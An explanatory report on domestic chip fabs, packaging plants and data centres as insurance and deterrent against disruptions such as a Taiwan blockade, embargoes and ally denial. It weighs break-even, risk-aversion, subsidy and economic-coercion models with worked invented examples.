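# Domestic Compute Capacity as Insurance and Deterrent Against Trade and Geopolitical Disruption

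## What domestic compute capacity is and which disruptions it can cover

Compute is the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply to train and run AI systems. Domestic compute capacity means the chip factories (fabs), packaging plants and data centres on a country's own territory, whoever owns them. Domestic supply often costs more than the cheapest foreign supply, and many governments pay part of the difference through grants and tax credits. They do this partly for security, because a war, a blockade, an embargo or a dispute with an ally could cut off what they buy abroad. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "maximal efficiency is not maximally secure," according to IANS's *US must de-risk China trade* (2026).

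Whether a domestic facility gives any protection depends on which part of the supply a disruption cuts. A fab makes chips and a data centre runs them, and each needs inputs that its host country may lack.

### Making the chip

Firms make an AI chip in three steps: design, fabrication and packaging (IAPS, *How AI Chips Are Made*). Other firms then build the chips into servers and mount the servers in data-centre racks.

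Most companies that design chips own no factories. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) traces how design firms, many of them in Silicon Valley, came to hire contract manufacturers, known as foundries, mostly in Asia. American firms held 51% of the design market in 2022 and 68% of the market for design software and licensed circuit designs, according to *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the US chip industry's trade association. The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) are all American.

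Manufacturing equipment comes from a handful of countries. American firms earned 47% of the world's revenue from it in 2022, Japanese firms 26% and firms from the European Union 18%. One European company, ASML of the Netherlands, has 87% of the market for lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. There is no way around its most advanced model: the OECD notes that a fab needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography to make chips of 5 nanometres and below. (The nanometre figure names a generation of manufacturing process; smaller means newer.)

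The supply of some raw materials is even more concentrated. China does most of the world's mining and refining of gallium, rare earths and several other critical minerals. The Wilson Center's *Dependencies in the US Semiconductor Industry* counts 30 goods at the raw-material stage for which the United States gets at least half its imports from a single country, and no finished goods for which it does. Building a fab at home therefore shifts a country's dependence to earlier stages of the supply chain but doesn't end it.

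Fabrication is the step that worries governments most. A new fab costs about $20 billion, by Bown and Wang's estimate, and few firms can run one at the leading edge. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took a record 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market-research firm TrendForce reported by Focus Taiwan. TSMC has also built fabs abroad, notably in Arizona, but Taiwan remains the centre of the industry.

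Just how dominant Taiwan is depends on whom one reads. Published figures for its share of "advanced" chips run from about 60% to 97%, and much of the spread comes from where each author draws the line around "advanced":

- Bloomberg Economics (2026) uses 62%. This is Taiwan's share of world capacity for cutting-edge logic chips (chips that process data, as opposed to storing it), as of 2024.
- Huang, in *Onshoring Semiconductor Production*, gives more than 90% for "the most advanced chips", with no cut-off in nanometres. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, gives the same figure for TSMC alone.
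- Bessent told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Taiwan makes 97% of "high-end chips", a term he left undefined in the remarks that Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan chip dominance biggest threat to world economy, says Bessent* carried. A newspaper report that World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* reprints called this a slight overstatement of industry estimates.

Different definitions explain only part of the variation in these figures. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) put Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nanometres at 92% and South Korea's at 8%. In 2024, the association and Boston Consulting Group used the same cut-off and put the shares at 69% and 31% for 2022, as Le reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The 23-point difference must come from the year or the method of counting. Capacity figures also include production lines that have no orders, so they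 can differ considerably from shares of chips sold.

The high figures are more accurate for AI chips. The OECD puts data-centre AI chips in the 3-to-5-nanometre class, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says almost all of them come from one company in Taiwan. For cars, phones and the rest of the economy, Bloomberg Economics' 62% and its 31% figure for Taiwan's share of less advanced chips are better guides.

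AI processors need memory to work. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Three firms make it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the memory and processor into one chip. TSMC also does this step, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, and packaging, rather than fabrication, was the first big bottleneck in AI chip supply, from late 2024 to early 2025.

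High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging may be harder to replace in an emergency than the fab itself. Epoch AI estimates that the four big AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, a government could in principle switch leading-edge lines elsewhere from phone processors to AI chips, but this memory and packaging have almost no other users whose share could be diverted. A country with a fab but no advanced packaging plant would also still have to send its wafers abroad to be packaged.

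### Running the chip

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% went to China, including the chips China makes itself. Older figures of three-quarters and 15%, which are still widely used, come from Epoch AI's May 2025 survey of known computing clusters. Because the two estimates use different methods, the lower figure for China doesn't necessarily mean its share fell.

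Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including machines located abroad. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 3% of the world's stock, with a very wide margin of error. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats its own data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound. "About a tenth" is therefore a fair summary of China's position, and any more precise figure would be a guess.

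Other countries have far less AI compute. The European Union hosts less than 5% of high-performance AI compute (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *The Compute Coalition*, 2026). Only 32 countries have any data centres built for AI (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Tony Blair Institute, 2026).

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but 22% of Ireland's. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites the global figure from an International Energy Agency estimate. The usual obstacle to powering a data centre is getting electricity to the site, because a country can have plenty of power in total and still lack the substations and lines to bring it to one place. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI data centre takes about 24 months from approval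 to operation in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany, so one started after a crisis begins would come too late to help. TIME reports that China, by contrast, has ample energy but too few chips.

The last layer is legal. A cloud company has to obey its home government, including any export controls, which forbid or require a licence for supplying goods, services or technology to foreigners. If an American company operates a data centre in Europe, an order from Washington could shut off the service even though the machines are undamaged. Paying for data centres on its own soil therefore does not guarantee a government control over them. Song and colleagues warn about "sovereignty as a service", in which foreign firms market local clouds and hardware bundles as independence while the customer's dependence deepens.

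### Four kinds of disruption

War or blockade dominates the debate. According to Bloomberg Economics, either could stop Taiwan's chip exports even if no missile hit a fab, because ships could not leave, supplies could not arrive, cyberattacks could cut the fabs' utilities, and engineers might refuse to work under siege. In a war, China might also halt its own exports, which would remove a further 32% of the world's capacity for older chips. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, which draws on a tabletop exercise with US officials and companies that depend on chips, concludes that there are generally no good short-term responses to the loss of Taiwan's supply. An earthquake or a long drought on the island, both of which Huang mentions, would also cut chip deliveries, though probably by less.

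An adversary can impose an embargo without going to war. Western governments have China in mind as the supplier that might do this, and its strength is in minerals and older chips. China had 33% of the world's capacity for logic chips of 28 nanometres and older in 2022, and Varadarajan and colleagues expect it to have 37% by 2032. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that Chinese overcapacity could drive other producers of these chips out of business. The chips are cheap, but most electronics, including weapons, depend on them. Subsidies for leading-edge fabs do little to reduce this exposure.

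An ally can also deny service by refusing to sell chips, closing a cloud account or withdrawing an AI model, as Anthropic had to do with its two most advanced models in June 2026 under a US export-control order. Chip production is open to the same pressure. Huang writes that Washington could threaten to withhold manufacturing equipment from Taiwan's foundries or to stop servicing the machines they already have, but thinks this would fundamentally damage relations with Taiwan. The same threat would probably work on any country's fabs, since all of them depend on the same few toolmakers.

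Unlike the other disruptions, physical damage at home hits domestic capacity itself. During the 2026 war with Iran, an Iranian drone struck an Amazon data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. The best protection against physical damage is capacity elsewhere, which may well mean abroad. A country that moves all its compute home gives up some of that protection.

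The table gives a rough judgement of what each kind of domestic capacity does in each case. Electricity has no row because every row depends on it.

| Capacity at home | War or blockade around Taiwan | Adversary's embargo | Denial by an ally | Physical damage at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fab with packaging plant | Replaces some lost chips, while foreign tools, memory and materials last | Little help if the embargo is on minerals or older chips | Helps if the ally refuses chips; no help in a cloud shutdown | No help; exposed itself |
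| Fab for older chips | Replaces some lost chips | Helps if the embargo is on older chips | Little help | No help; exposed itself |
| Data centre with a foreign operator | Keeps installed chips running | Keeps installed chips running | No help if the operator's government orders a shutdown | Helps only if another site survives |
| Data centre with a domestic operator | Keeps installed chips running | Keeps installed chips running | Keeps installed chips running, but not the ally's closed models | Helps only if another site survives |

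If chip deliveries stop, a domestic data centre can keep running the chips it already has, but it does not replace the lost deliveries. How useful that is depends on which other countries have also lost their supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, a country with 3% of the stock whose deliveries stopped while everyone else's continued would have about 1% a year later. A war over Taiwan would stop nearly everyone's deliveries at once, so the country would keep roughly its old share of a stock that had almost stopped growing. In both cases the protection would fade slowly, since operators normally replace chips and servers every three to six years.

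A domestic fab would not help a country's hospitals if a foreign cloud provider cut them off tomorrow. Its wafers take months to become chips, and the chips then need servers, a building and someone willing to operate them. The hospitals would need a data centre whose operator answers to the country's own courts, with models that will still run there. Closed foreign models do not meet that last condition, but open-weight models do, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on their own machines.

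### The terms of the insurance question

Treating domestic capacity as insurance requires three quantities. The premium is the extra yearly cost of domestic supply over the cheapest foreign supply. The share of loss avoided is the fraction of a disruption's damage that the domestic capacity would prevent. The break-even probability is the yearly chance of disruption at which the expected loss avoided equals the premium. It is calculated by dividing the premium by the loss the capacity would prevent if a disruption happened. The capacity is worth buying as insurance alone if the real chance of disruption is higher than the break-even probability. If the chance is lower, the government needs another reason to buy it, such as jobs or military use.

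The share of loss avoided is the easiest of the three to get wrong, because it depends on both the kind of capacity and the kind of disruption. A leading-edge fab might prevent a fair part of the damage from a blockade of Taiwan but none of the damage from a cloud shutdown. The share can also be much smaller than the fab's output suggests. A plant that could meet a fifth of national demand in peacetime will meet less if its memory chips come from South Korea through the same contested waters. When the share is zero, as it is for a foreign-run data centre if the operator's own government orders the shutdown, the premium is not justified, however likely the disruption is.

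## Economic models of when domestic capacity is worth its extra cost

The break-even test fits into one inequality. Write p for the yearly probability of a disruption, L for the loss it would cause, m for the share of loss avoided and c for the premium. A government that cares only about the average outcome should buy the capacity if

p × L × m > c.

Domestic capacity here mostly means fabs and packaging plants, because those are what economists have modelled, but the inequality works for data centres too.

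In an invented example, a disruption has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost the country $1 trillion. Domestic fabs would avoid 10% of that loss, or $100 billion, so their expected saving is $2 billion a year (2% of $100 billion). If the premium is $5 billion a year, the fabs cost more than they are expected to save. They would break even if the yearly chance of disruption were 5% (an average of once every 20 years), or if they avoided 25% of the loss.

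The inputs to this formula are easy to get wrong. The premium has to include the whole extra cost, whoever pays it. If taxpayers give a fab $3 billion a year and its customers pay $2 billion more for its chips than they would abroad, c is $5 billion. The loss has to be the country's own, but many published estimates of losses from a war over Taiwan cover the whole world. And m does not rise in proportion to capacity. In a shortage, a government would presumably send the first chips to power grids, hospitals and the armed forces, where they prevent the most damage, so a country's first fab may prevent more loss than its fifth. It therefore makes sense to compare the loss each additional plant would prevent with the amount it adds to the premium.

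The inequality also takes p as given, although domestic fabs might themselves make an attack or an embargo more or less likely.

### The scarcest input

An AI chip needs memory and packaging as well as a processor, so the scarcest of these limits how many chips a country can finish. Suppose that in a crisis a country's fabs could make a quarter of the processors it needs, but its packaging plants could finish only 5% of the chips it needs. If the loss avoided is proportional to the number of chips, m is 5%, and the expected saving in the example drops to $1 billion a year. Another fab would not increase that saving, but enough packaging to finish all the processors would raise m to 25% and bring the purchase to break-even, provided the packaging added nothing to the premium.

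TSMC's fabs in Arizona have been in roughly this position. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went to Phoenix to celebrate the first Nvidia AI chip made in the United States. But the chip still had to go to a factory in Taiwan for packaging, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a *New York Times* investigation of February 2026. In a blockade, a fab that depends on Taiwan for this step would add little AI compute, however many wafers it made. It could still supply chips that need only ordinary packaging.

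An input's price is a poor guide to how much harm losing it would do. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains this with a standard result from production theory: for a small price change, the percentage rise in a product's cost equals the percentage rise in the input's price multiplied by the input's share of the cost. Suppose that gallium makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip (again an invented figure). If its price doubles, the chip costs about 0.1% more, but if no gallium arrives, nobody can make the chip. A list of a fab's largest expenses could therefore omit an input whose loss would halt production.

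Akimitsu also measured how concentrated the supply of each input is. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need. These figures show where a single supplier could stop production, but which input runs out first depends on the disruption. ASML's hold on extreme-ultraviolet lithography would probably matter little in the first months of a blockade of Taiwan, because the machines already in Arizona would keep working. A fab uses up materials continuously, however, so it can run only as long as its stocks last.

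For every mineral with reported reserves, Akimitsu found that reserves were less concentrated among countries than refining was. Other countries have the ore but lack the plants to refine it. For some of them, building a refinery might raise m more cheaply than building another fab.

### Risk aversion and very large losses

People who buy insurance value a dollar saved in a crisis more than a dollar of premium paid in a good year, though the analysis so far has counted them equally. Money is worth more to these people when they are poorer. Economists often describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which sets how fast the value of an extra dollar rises as consumption falls. If the coefficient is 2 and consumption falls by a fraction x, an extra dollar is worth 1/(1 − x)² times as much as before.

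This changes the example only slightly. A loss of $1 trillion is about 3.2% of the American economy, which is roughly $31 trillion. After a 3.2% fall in consumption, a dollar saved is worth 1.07 times as much, so the expected saving rises from $2 billion to $2.1 billion. The coefficient would have to be about 28 to make the fabs worth their $5 billion premium, far above the values economists normally use.

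US output would fall 11% if Taiwan's chips stopped coming, according to a confidential report that the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned in 2022 and Mickle described. After a fall that large, a dollar saved would be worth 1.26 times as much as before. A loss of this size would change the answer in the example, but mainly because L would be more than three times as large, so the fabs would pass the test even without risk aversion.

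Rare catastrophes also raise the expected saving. Suppose nine disruptions in ten cost $1,000 billion, as before, but one in ten costs $10,000 billion, about a third of a year's output. The catastrophe has only a 0.2% chance of happening each year, but with risk aversion of 2, the expected saving rises to $6.3 billion. More than two-thirds of that comes from the catastrophe.

| Invented case (2% yearly chance of disruption, $5 billion premium) | Expected saving, no risk aversion | Expected saving, risk aversion of 2 |
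|---|---|---|
| Loss of $1,000 billion, fabs avoid 10% | $2.0 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Loss of 11% of output ($3,410 billion), fabs avoid 10% | $6.8 billion | $8.6 billion |
| One disruption in ten costs $10,000 billion, fabs avoid 10% of every loss | $3.8 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Same, but fabs avoid only 2% of the $10,000 billion loss | $2.2 billion | $2.8 billion |

The table includes the last row because the 10% figure is doubtful in the worst case. A loss of $10,000 billion would probably mean a war between great powers, and in such a war memory, materials and spare parts might stop arriving as well. If the fabs then avoided only 2% of the damage, they would fail the test again. Anyone who uses the worst case to justify domestic fabs therefore has to show that the fabs would still work in it.

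Averages can also hide how unevenly a loss falls. If the whole $1,000 billion fell on a tenth of the population, those people would lose about a third of their consumption, and a dollar saved for them would be worth 2.2 times as much. That would raise the expected saving to $4.4 billion, still slightly less than the premium.

Benigno's *Tariffs as National Security Tools* drops the assumption that losses grow smoothly. In the model, which Benigno built with the economist Aurélien Eyquem, people need a minimum amount of some essential good, and welfare collapses if they get less. If imports of the good could stop altogether, the country has to keep enough capacity at home to produce that minimum, even when foreign producers are cheaper. Differences in productivity between countries then affect only how much this security costs. The probability of a disruption, which determined the answer in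 the example, hardly matters in this model.

This reasoning suits a small, definite need, such as chips for weapons or computing for hospital records. It is a much weaker argument for making a fifth of a country's AI chips at home, because people could postpone or give up many uses of those chips, though with some loss. A government that relies on this reasoning needs a defensible estimate of the minimum required, since almost any industry can describe its product as essential.

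### Why chip buyers may insure too little

American chip buyers had plenty of warning about Taiwan. The White House gave semiconductor executives a classified briefing in the autumn of 2021. In July 2023 the heads of the CIA and of US national intelligence told the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm that China's military spending could mean a move on Taiwan in 2027. The companies still didn't place significant new orders for American-made chips, six people close to the industry told Mickle. Industry executives said these chips cost over 25% more, and TSMC's Arizona chips were a generation behind those it made in Taiwan. The executives' reasoning was "If we're screwed, everyone else is screwed", according to Bill Wiseman, who co-leads McKinsey's semiconductor practice.

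Relying on Taiwanese chips can be reasonable for a single company. Suppose a phone maker spends $4 billion a year on chips, and buying American would cost it an extra $1 billion a year while its rivals kept paying the lower price. If the yearly chance of a blockade is 2%, switching pays only if having chips during the blockade would save the company at least $50 billion. Some of the benefit would go to others, including customers who could still buy a phone and businesses that sell things through it. The company leaves out the benefits it cannot charge for. If all its rivals also depend on Taiwan, it need not fear that one of them will pull ahead during a blockade.

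Other economists also find underinsurance, but for different reasons. *Choosing Between Protectionism and Free Trade in an Uncertain World* models a small country where producers care only about average returns while consumers dislike risk, so the country specialises in exports more than its consumers would like. Gehrig and Stenbacka (2026), in *Strategic Investment in Supply Chain Resilience under Geopolitical Interference*, model a domestic firm whose foreign rival can disrupt its supplies, and find that the firm invests too little in protecting itself. Kooi (2024), in *Power and Resilience*, adds that a resilient country gets better terms in a dispute with an adversary, a benefit that no company is paid for.

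The chip buyers were not necessarily wrong. The executives at the 2021 briefing doubted that China would damage its own economy by seizing Taiwan. A company that puts the yearly chance at 0.2% instead of 2% will turn down the insurance even if it would bear the whole loss itself. At least one buyer, Tesla, did act. It agreed in 2025 to have Samsung make chips for it in Texas, and three people familiar with the matter told Mickle that Elon Musk had pursued the deal out of concern about an attack on Taiwan. A subsidy for such contracts would partly pay companies for what they would have done anyway.

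Even if companies ignore part of the loss, a subsidy may not be worthwhile. In the first example, the fabs cost $5 billion a year and save $2 billion, and L already includes everyone's losses. The country should therefore not build them, however short-sighted its companies are.

### When companies buy too much protection

Companies can even protect themselves more than they should. Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023), in *Supply Chain Resilience*, modelled a country in which each company makes a distinct product from one critical input. Foreign suppliers charge less than home suppliers but are more likely to fail. A company can sign up a home supplier, a foreign supplier or both, and pays a fixed cost for each. A single supplier may fail on its own, or a shock may cut off every supplier in one country. A company with both kinds of supplier buys from the home one only when the foreign one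 is unavailable. Companies maximise expected profit, and consumers are neutral towards risk.

A company that pays for a backup has no reason to consider the effects on its customers and surviving rivals. Customers gain because they can still buy a product they value at more than its price, while rivals lose because some of those customers would otherwise have bought from them. Suppose a backup earns the company $10 billion in a crisis, $6 billion of it at its rivals' expense. If customers gain $6 billion beyond what they pay, society also gains $10 billion, and the company's incentive to buy the backup is exactly right. If customers gain only $3 billion, society gains $7 billion, and the incentive is too strong.

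Which of these happens depends on how demand responds to price. Economists often assume constant elasticity, meaning that a 1% price rise always cuts sales by the same percentage, whatever the starting price. The two effects then cancel, but companies still charge more than their products cost to make, so people buy too few of them. In theory a government could correct this by subsidising consumers at a different rate for each product and each kind of crisis, but governments rarely do this. Grossman and colleagues show that without consumer subsidies, the best policy is to subsidise companies that keep both a home and a foreign supplier, but not companies that move all their purchases home.

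For many consumer goods, though, buyers become more sensitive to price as the price rises. Few would pay much more than the going rate, so they gain less from a product staying on sale than rival companies lose. If the government also pays the ideal consumer subsidies, companies then spend too much on protection. Under translog demand, a standard version of this pattern, a second supplier adds twice as much to a company's expected profit as to society's welfare. The ideal policy is then a tax on having two suppliers, equal to the full cost of signing up the second one.

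The results are less straightforward with such demand and no consumer subsidies. Counterintuitively, the government should lean towards foreign supply if foreign suppliers are riskier but hardly cheaper. If the risks are similar but the costs are very different, it may do better to favour domestic suppliers. This is because profit margins are widest, and an extra supplier is therefore most useful, when the fewest companies are still selling.

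The case for taxing protection probably does not carry over to a blockade of Taiwan. The model assumes that a surviving supplier can deliver any quantity. In a real chip shortage, the working fabs would be full, so a company that had paid for extra capacity would take few sales from rivals already selling all they could make. Grossman and colleagues also count only the buyers and sellers of the final product. They leave out car factories idled by a missing chip and consumers who fear a large loss more than they value an equal gain. Including them would make protection more valuable. The objection to treating a shortage as proof that companies had prepared too little still applies.

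### Skills that a country cannot rebuild in a crisis

Grossman and colleagues assume that a domestic supplier is always available to a company that wants one. But a country that stopped making chips years ago may have nobody left who can make them. Traiberman and Rotemberg (2023), in *Precautionary protectionism*, account for this by assuming that a country cannot start producing new goods once a crisis has begun. Their 2022 working paper used a milder assumption, "rustiness": if a country isn't making a good today, making it tomorrow will cost relatively more. In both versions, the crisis is a jump in demand for imported goods. A government that anticipates the crisis uses tariffs beforehand to keep the country making more kinds of goods than it would under free trade.

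The history of the chip industry supports the assumption about lost skills. Miao (2024), in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, found that over 90% of foundries' technology upgrades since 2003 advanced by a single generation. Companies that stop competing to make advanced chips rarely start again.

Even so, Traiberman and Rotemberg conclude that a government should never protect goods in which the country's cost disadvantage is too great, including goods that the crisis hits directly. One reason is that importing these goods may still be cheaper during the crisis. Suppose an imported chip normally costs $100 and a crisis would raise the price to $150. A country that can make the chip for $125 may want to keep a small production line going at a loss, so that it can expand in the crisis and save $25 on each chip. A country that needs $300 to make the chip would still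 import it at $150, so it would never use the skill it had paid for years to preserve.

Between these extremes, the government has to weigh the yearly cost of protection against the extra demand in a crisis. In the working paper, the best amount of protection does not always rise with the size of the shock or with uncertainty about that size.

All this assumes that imports remain available at some price. A complete blockade or embargo could cut them off, and then even the $300 chip could be worth making, as in Benigno's model. Which model fits depends on whether other foreign suppliers would still sell. Some would probably still sell older chips, since several countries make them. But if the world lost Taiwan's leading-edge fabs, a country without its own might find no supplier with AI chips to spare.

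The size of the cost disadvantage also differs between countries. Chips made in the United States cost about a quarter more than Taiwan's, so the country resembles the $125 producer. A small state with no fabs and few chip engineers is closer to the $300 producer, and under the model it has no reason to start a leading-edge fab. It might still have a reason to pay for data centres, where its disadvantage may be much smaller.

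### Tariffs or subsidies

Benigno also recommends tariffs as one way to keep essential production at home. Kooi argues that it is better to subsidise fabs directly. A tariff raises the price of imported chips for every company that uses them, even in years when the imports arrive safely. In Kooi's model, a country too small to influence world prices should set its tariffs at zero and subsidise investment instead. A reader raised the same objection to tariffs in a comment on Benigno's post. Ossa and Redding, in a 2026 working paper for the Hoover Institution, also write that other policies can support a particular industry better than tariffs can.

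Tariffs raise revenue and give chip buyers a reason to order from domestic fabs, which a construction grant alone does not do. These models leave out both advantages. The choice between tariffs and grants matters for the insurance calculation because it changes c. A tariff on all imported chips to sustain a few domestic fabs can make each unit of protection very expensive.

### Putting numbers on the chip industry

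Miao comes closest to calculating how large a chip subsidy should be. In the model, foundries first decide how much capacity to build in the United States, in China and in the rest of the world. Trade then either continues or stops, and if it stops, each fab can supply only its own region. The US government can subsidise fabs in the United States. Miao estimated demand and research costs from industry data up to 2023 and put the cost of building capacity in the United States, before government incentives, at 7.5% above East Asia's.

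At a 20% risk of disruption, the best American subsidy is 16.7% of the investment. At a 35% risk it is 25%, the same rate as the tax credit in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that subsidises domestic chipmaking. American taxpayers pay for the whole subsidy, but foreign buyers share the benefit of American fabs while trade continues. When trade stops, American buyers get all of the fabs' output, so the best subsidy rises with the risk of disruption.

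These risks are much higher than they look because the model runs in quarters. A 35% quarterly risk means an 82% chance that trade stops at least once in a year, and a 20% quarterly risk means a 59% chance. The 2% yearly chance in the invented example would be about 0.5% a quarter. Miao derived the 20% from research on how spikes in an index of geopolitical tension affect the probability of economic disasters, so it is not a forecast that chip trade will stop.

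Miao's work is better evidence that the right subsidy depends heavily on the risk of disruption than it is for any particular rate, so it does not show that the CHIPS Act rate is far too high. Each stoppage in the model lasts only one quarter, and Miao reports that a small risk of a permanent break has about the same effect as a larger risk of temporary ones. The model also counts only chip buyers' gains minus the cost of the subsidy, leaving out jobs and the knock-on losses in other industries. Including those losses would justify a larger subsidy. However, the model covers only fabrication, so in it an American fab can serve American customers during a crisis without memory from South Korea or packaging in Taiwan. Accounting for the scarcest input would reduce the justified subsidy.

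Kooi avoids the problem of probability by asking only which American industries would gain most from a little more domestic capacity. Kooi simulated two versions of a war over Taiwan. In the version where only trade between Taiwan and the United States collapses, semiconductors rank first, because other goods cannot easily replace them and a large part of American chip imports comes from Taiwan. The value of bringing home the most exposed industries rose more than fivefold between 1997 and 2017 as trade with China grew. A government could use such a ranking to decide where to spend first, but not how much to spend, because that depends on how far resilience improves the country's bargaining position, which nobody has measured.

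In Miao's model, with a 20% risk of disruption, a 25% American subsidy also leaves chip buyers in the rest of the world 4.6% better off on average, mostly because it speeds up innovation. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that subsidies can have positive global effects in industries whose benefits cross borders. But the subsidy also draws some capacity away from other regions, so when trade stops, buyers there pay more for chips than they would have without the subsidy. Governments outside the United States can therefore benefit from American fabs in normal years without contributing, but they can't count on them as insurance.

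## Models and arguments about deterrence: supply threats and war over Taiwan

The break-even test treats the chance of a disruption as fixed, but a government's own fabs and data centres might change it in two ways. A supplier may be less likely to threaten a cut-off if the country has its own source of supply and so has less to fear. New fabs outside Taiwan might also make war over the island more likely, by reducing the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips, which may deter China from attacking or commit the United States to Taiwan's defence. The two claims are separate, so a government can accept the first and reject the second.

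### What a supply threat is worth

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a powerful country that threatens to withhold a product from foreigners unless they do what it asks. Domestic capacity here can mean a fab or a data centre, whichever could replace the withheld product.

The model has three stages. First, every government sets its subsidies, taxes and import limits. Next, the powerful country, called the hegemon, tells each foreign company to meet a demand or lose access to the product. The demand might be for money, a change of suppliers or a political concession, and a company accepts if meeting it costs less than losing access would. Production takes place in the third stage.

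The hegemon's power over a company is the difference between what the company earns with the hegemon's product and what it would earn with the next best source. Suppose a European firm earns $100 million a year using an American cloud and would earn $70 million using the best alternative. Washington could demand concessions that cost the firm up to $30 million. If a domestic cloud then improves so much that the firm could earn $90 million with it, the limit falls to $10 million, even if the firm never switches.

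Both governments try to change this gap before anyone makes a threat. The hegemon can widen it by making its product cheaper or by weakening the alternatives. Clayton and colleagues give the example of subsidised Chinese exports. Their low prices win foreign markets and keep rival producers small, so buyers have nowhere else to buy if China later cuts them off. The buyer's government narrows the gap by supporting an alternative at home.

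### Why the last tenth of a market matters most

Power rises steeply as one supplier approaches full control. In the model, a country buys a basket of foreign versions of a product, and the hegemon controls a share ω of that spending. If the hegemon withdraws, the effective price of the basket is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign version with another. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are harder to replace. The table applies their formula to several market shares.

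| Hegemon's share of foreign supply | Price multiple, goods (σ = 6) | Price multiple, finance (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 19 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 366 |

In finance, cutting the hegemon's share from 50% to 40% barely changes the damage it can threaten, but cutting it from 90% to 80% reduces the price multiple from 19 to 8. The buyer's total loss also depends on how much it spends on the product and how well domestic versions can replace foreign ones.

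Clayton and colleagues used trade and production data for 2019 to estimate that almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing. Finance is an important source of American power, especially when allies join in, because the United States and its allies often supply more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that a country imports. If a rival supplier took 10% of the market, a small or medium-sized economy could resist much of the American pressure. A supplier with that share has little power of its own, so the economy would not become dependent on it.

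Modest diversification can therefore greatly improve security if it targets products that one country nearly monopolises. Gallium is an obvious candidate, since China produces nearly all of it. By this reasoning, refineries elsewhere that supplied a tenth of the market would remove much more than a tenth of China's leverage.

Clayton and colleagues also warn about every country doing this alone. In their simplest version, the hegemon takes the whole gap, so the buyer ends up no better off than if it had used only its own alternative from the start. The buyer's best policy is then to ban the hegemon's service and subsidise a domestic one. But a global payment system is more useful when more countries use it, so each departure makes it less useful to those who remain and gives them another reason to leave. The countries all end up with small systems of their own, and all are worse off than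 in a world without coercion.

The general version of the model predicts only a tendency in this direction. The hegemon can prevent some of the damage by binding itself to small demands, which persuades other countries to keep using its service. In the simple model, both sides gain from such a promise. Chips have large economies of scale too, so a similar problem could arise if many governments each insisted on a leading-edge fab.

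### Where the model fits compute poorly

The estimates cover two categories, finance and all other goods and services. They include no separate figure for chips or cloud computing, and Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that broad averages can hide China's hold over particular minerals.

The model also makes it too easy to replace a lost supplier. It assumes a company can rearrange all its purchases and buy whatever it needs from the remaining suppliers at unchanged prices. That is plausible when the hegemon threatens one small country, because a foundry with 10% of the market could probably find enough wafers for a customer that needs 1%. But if a blockade stopped Taiwan's exports to everyone, the same foundry would face orders from the whole world. The result about modest diversification therefore applies much more to coercion than to a blockade.

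Another difficulty is that the model describes the medium run, in which companies can change suppliers but a country cannot build a new industry after being cut off. Clayton and colleagues list construction time as a subject for later work. In the first months after a cut-off, a chip buyer may have fewer options than their formula assumes.

An alternative source may also depend on the country making the threat. A European fab that relies on American tools, for example, is a weak defence against a US threat to cut off supplies. It would offer more protection against a Chinese threat to withhold older chips, as long as its gallium and other materials came from outside China.

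Finally, the model has only one hegemon. A country that wants to escape American pressure might turn to Chinese suppliers, and Washington might punish it for doing so. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), by the same three economists, considers a case of this kind, in which the United States wants a small European country to stop using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology company. It could threaten the government or companies one at a time. Each company that gives in considers only its own losses, although its departure makes the Huawei network less useful to everyone still on it. The government would take this wider damage into account, so companies can be easier to coerce.

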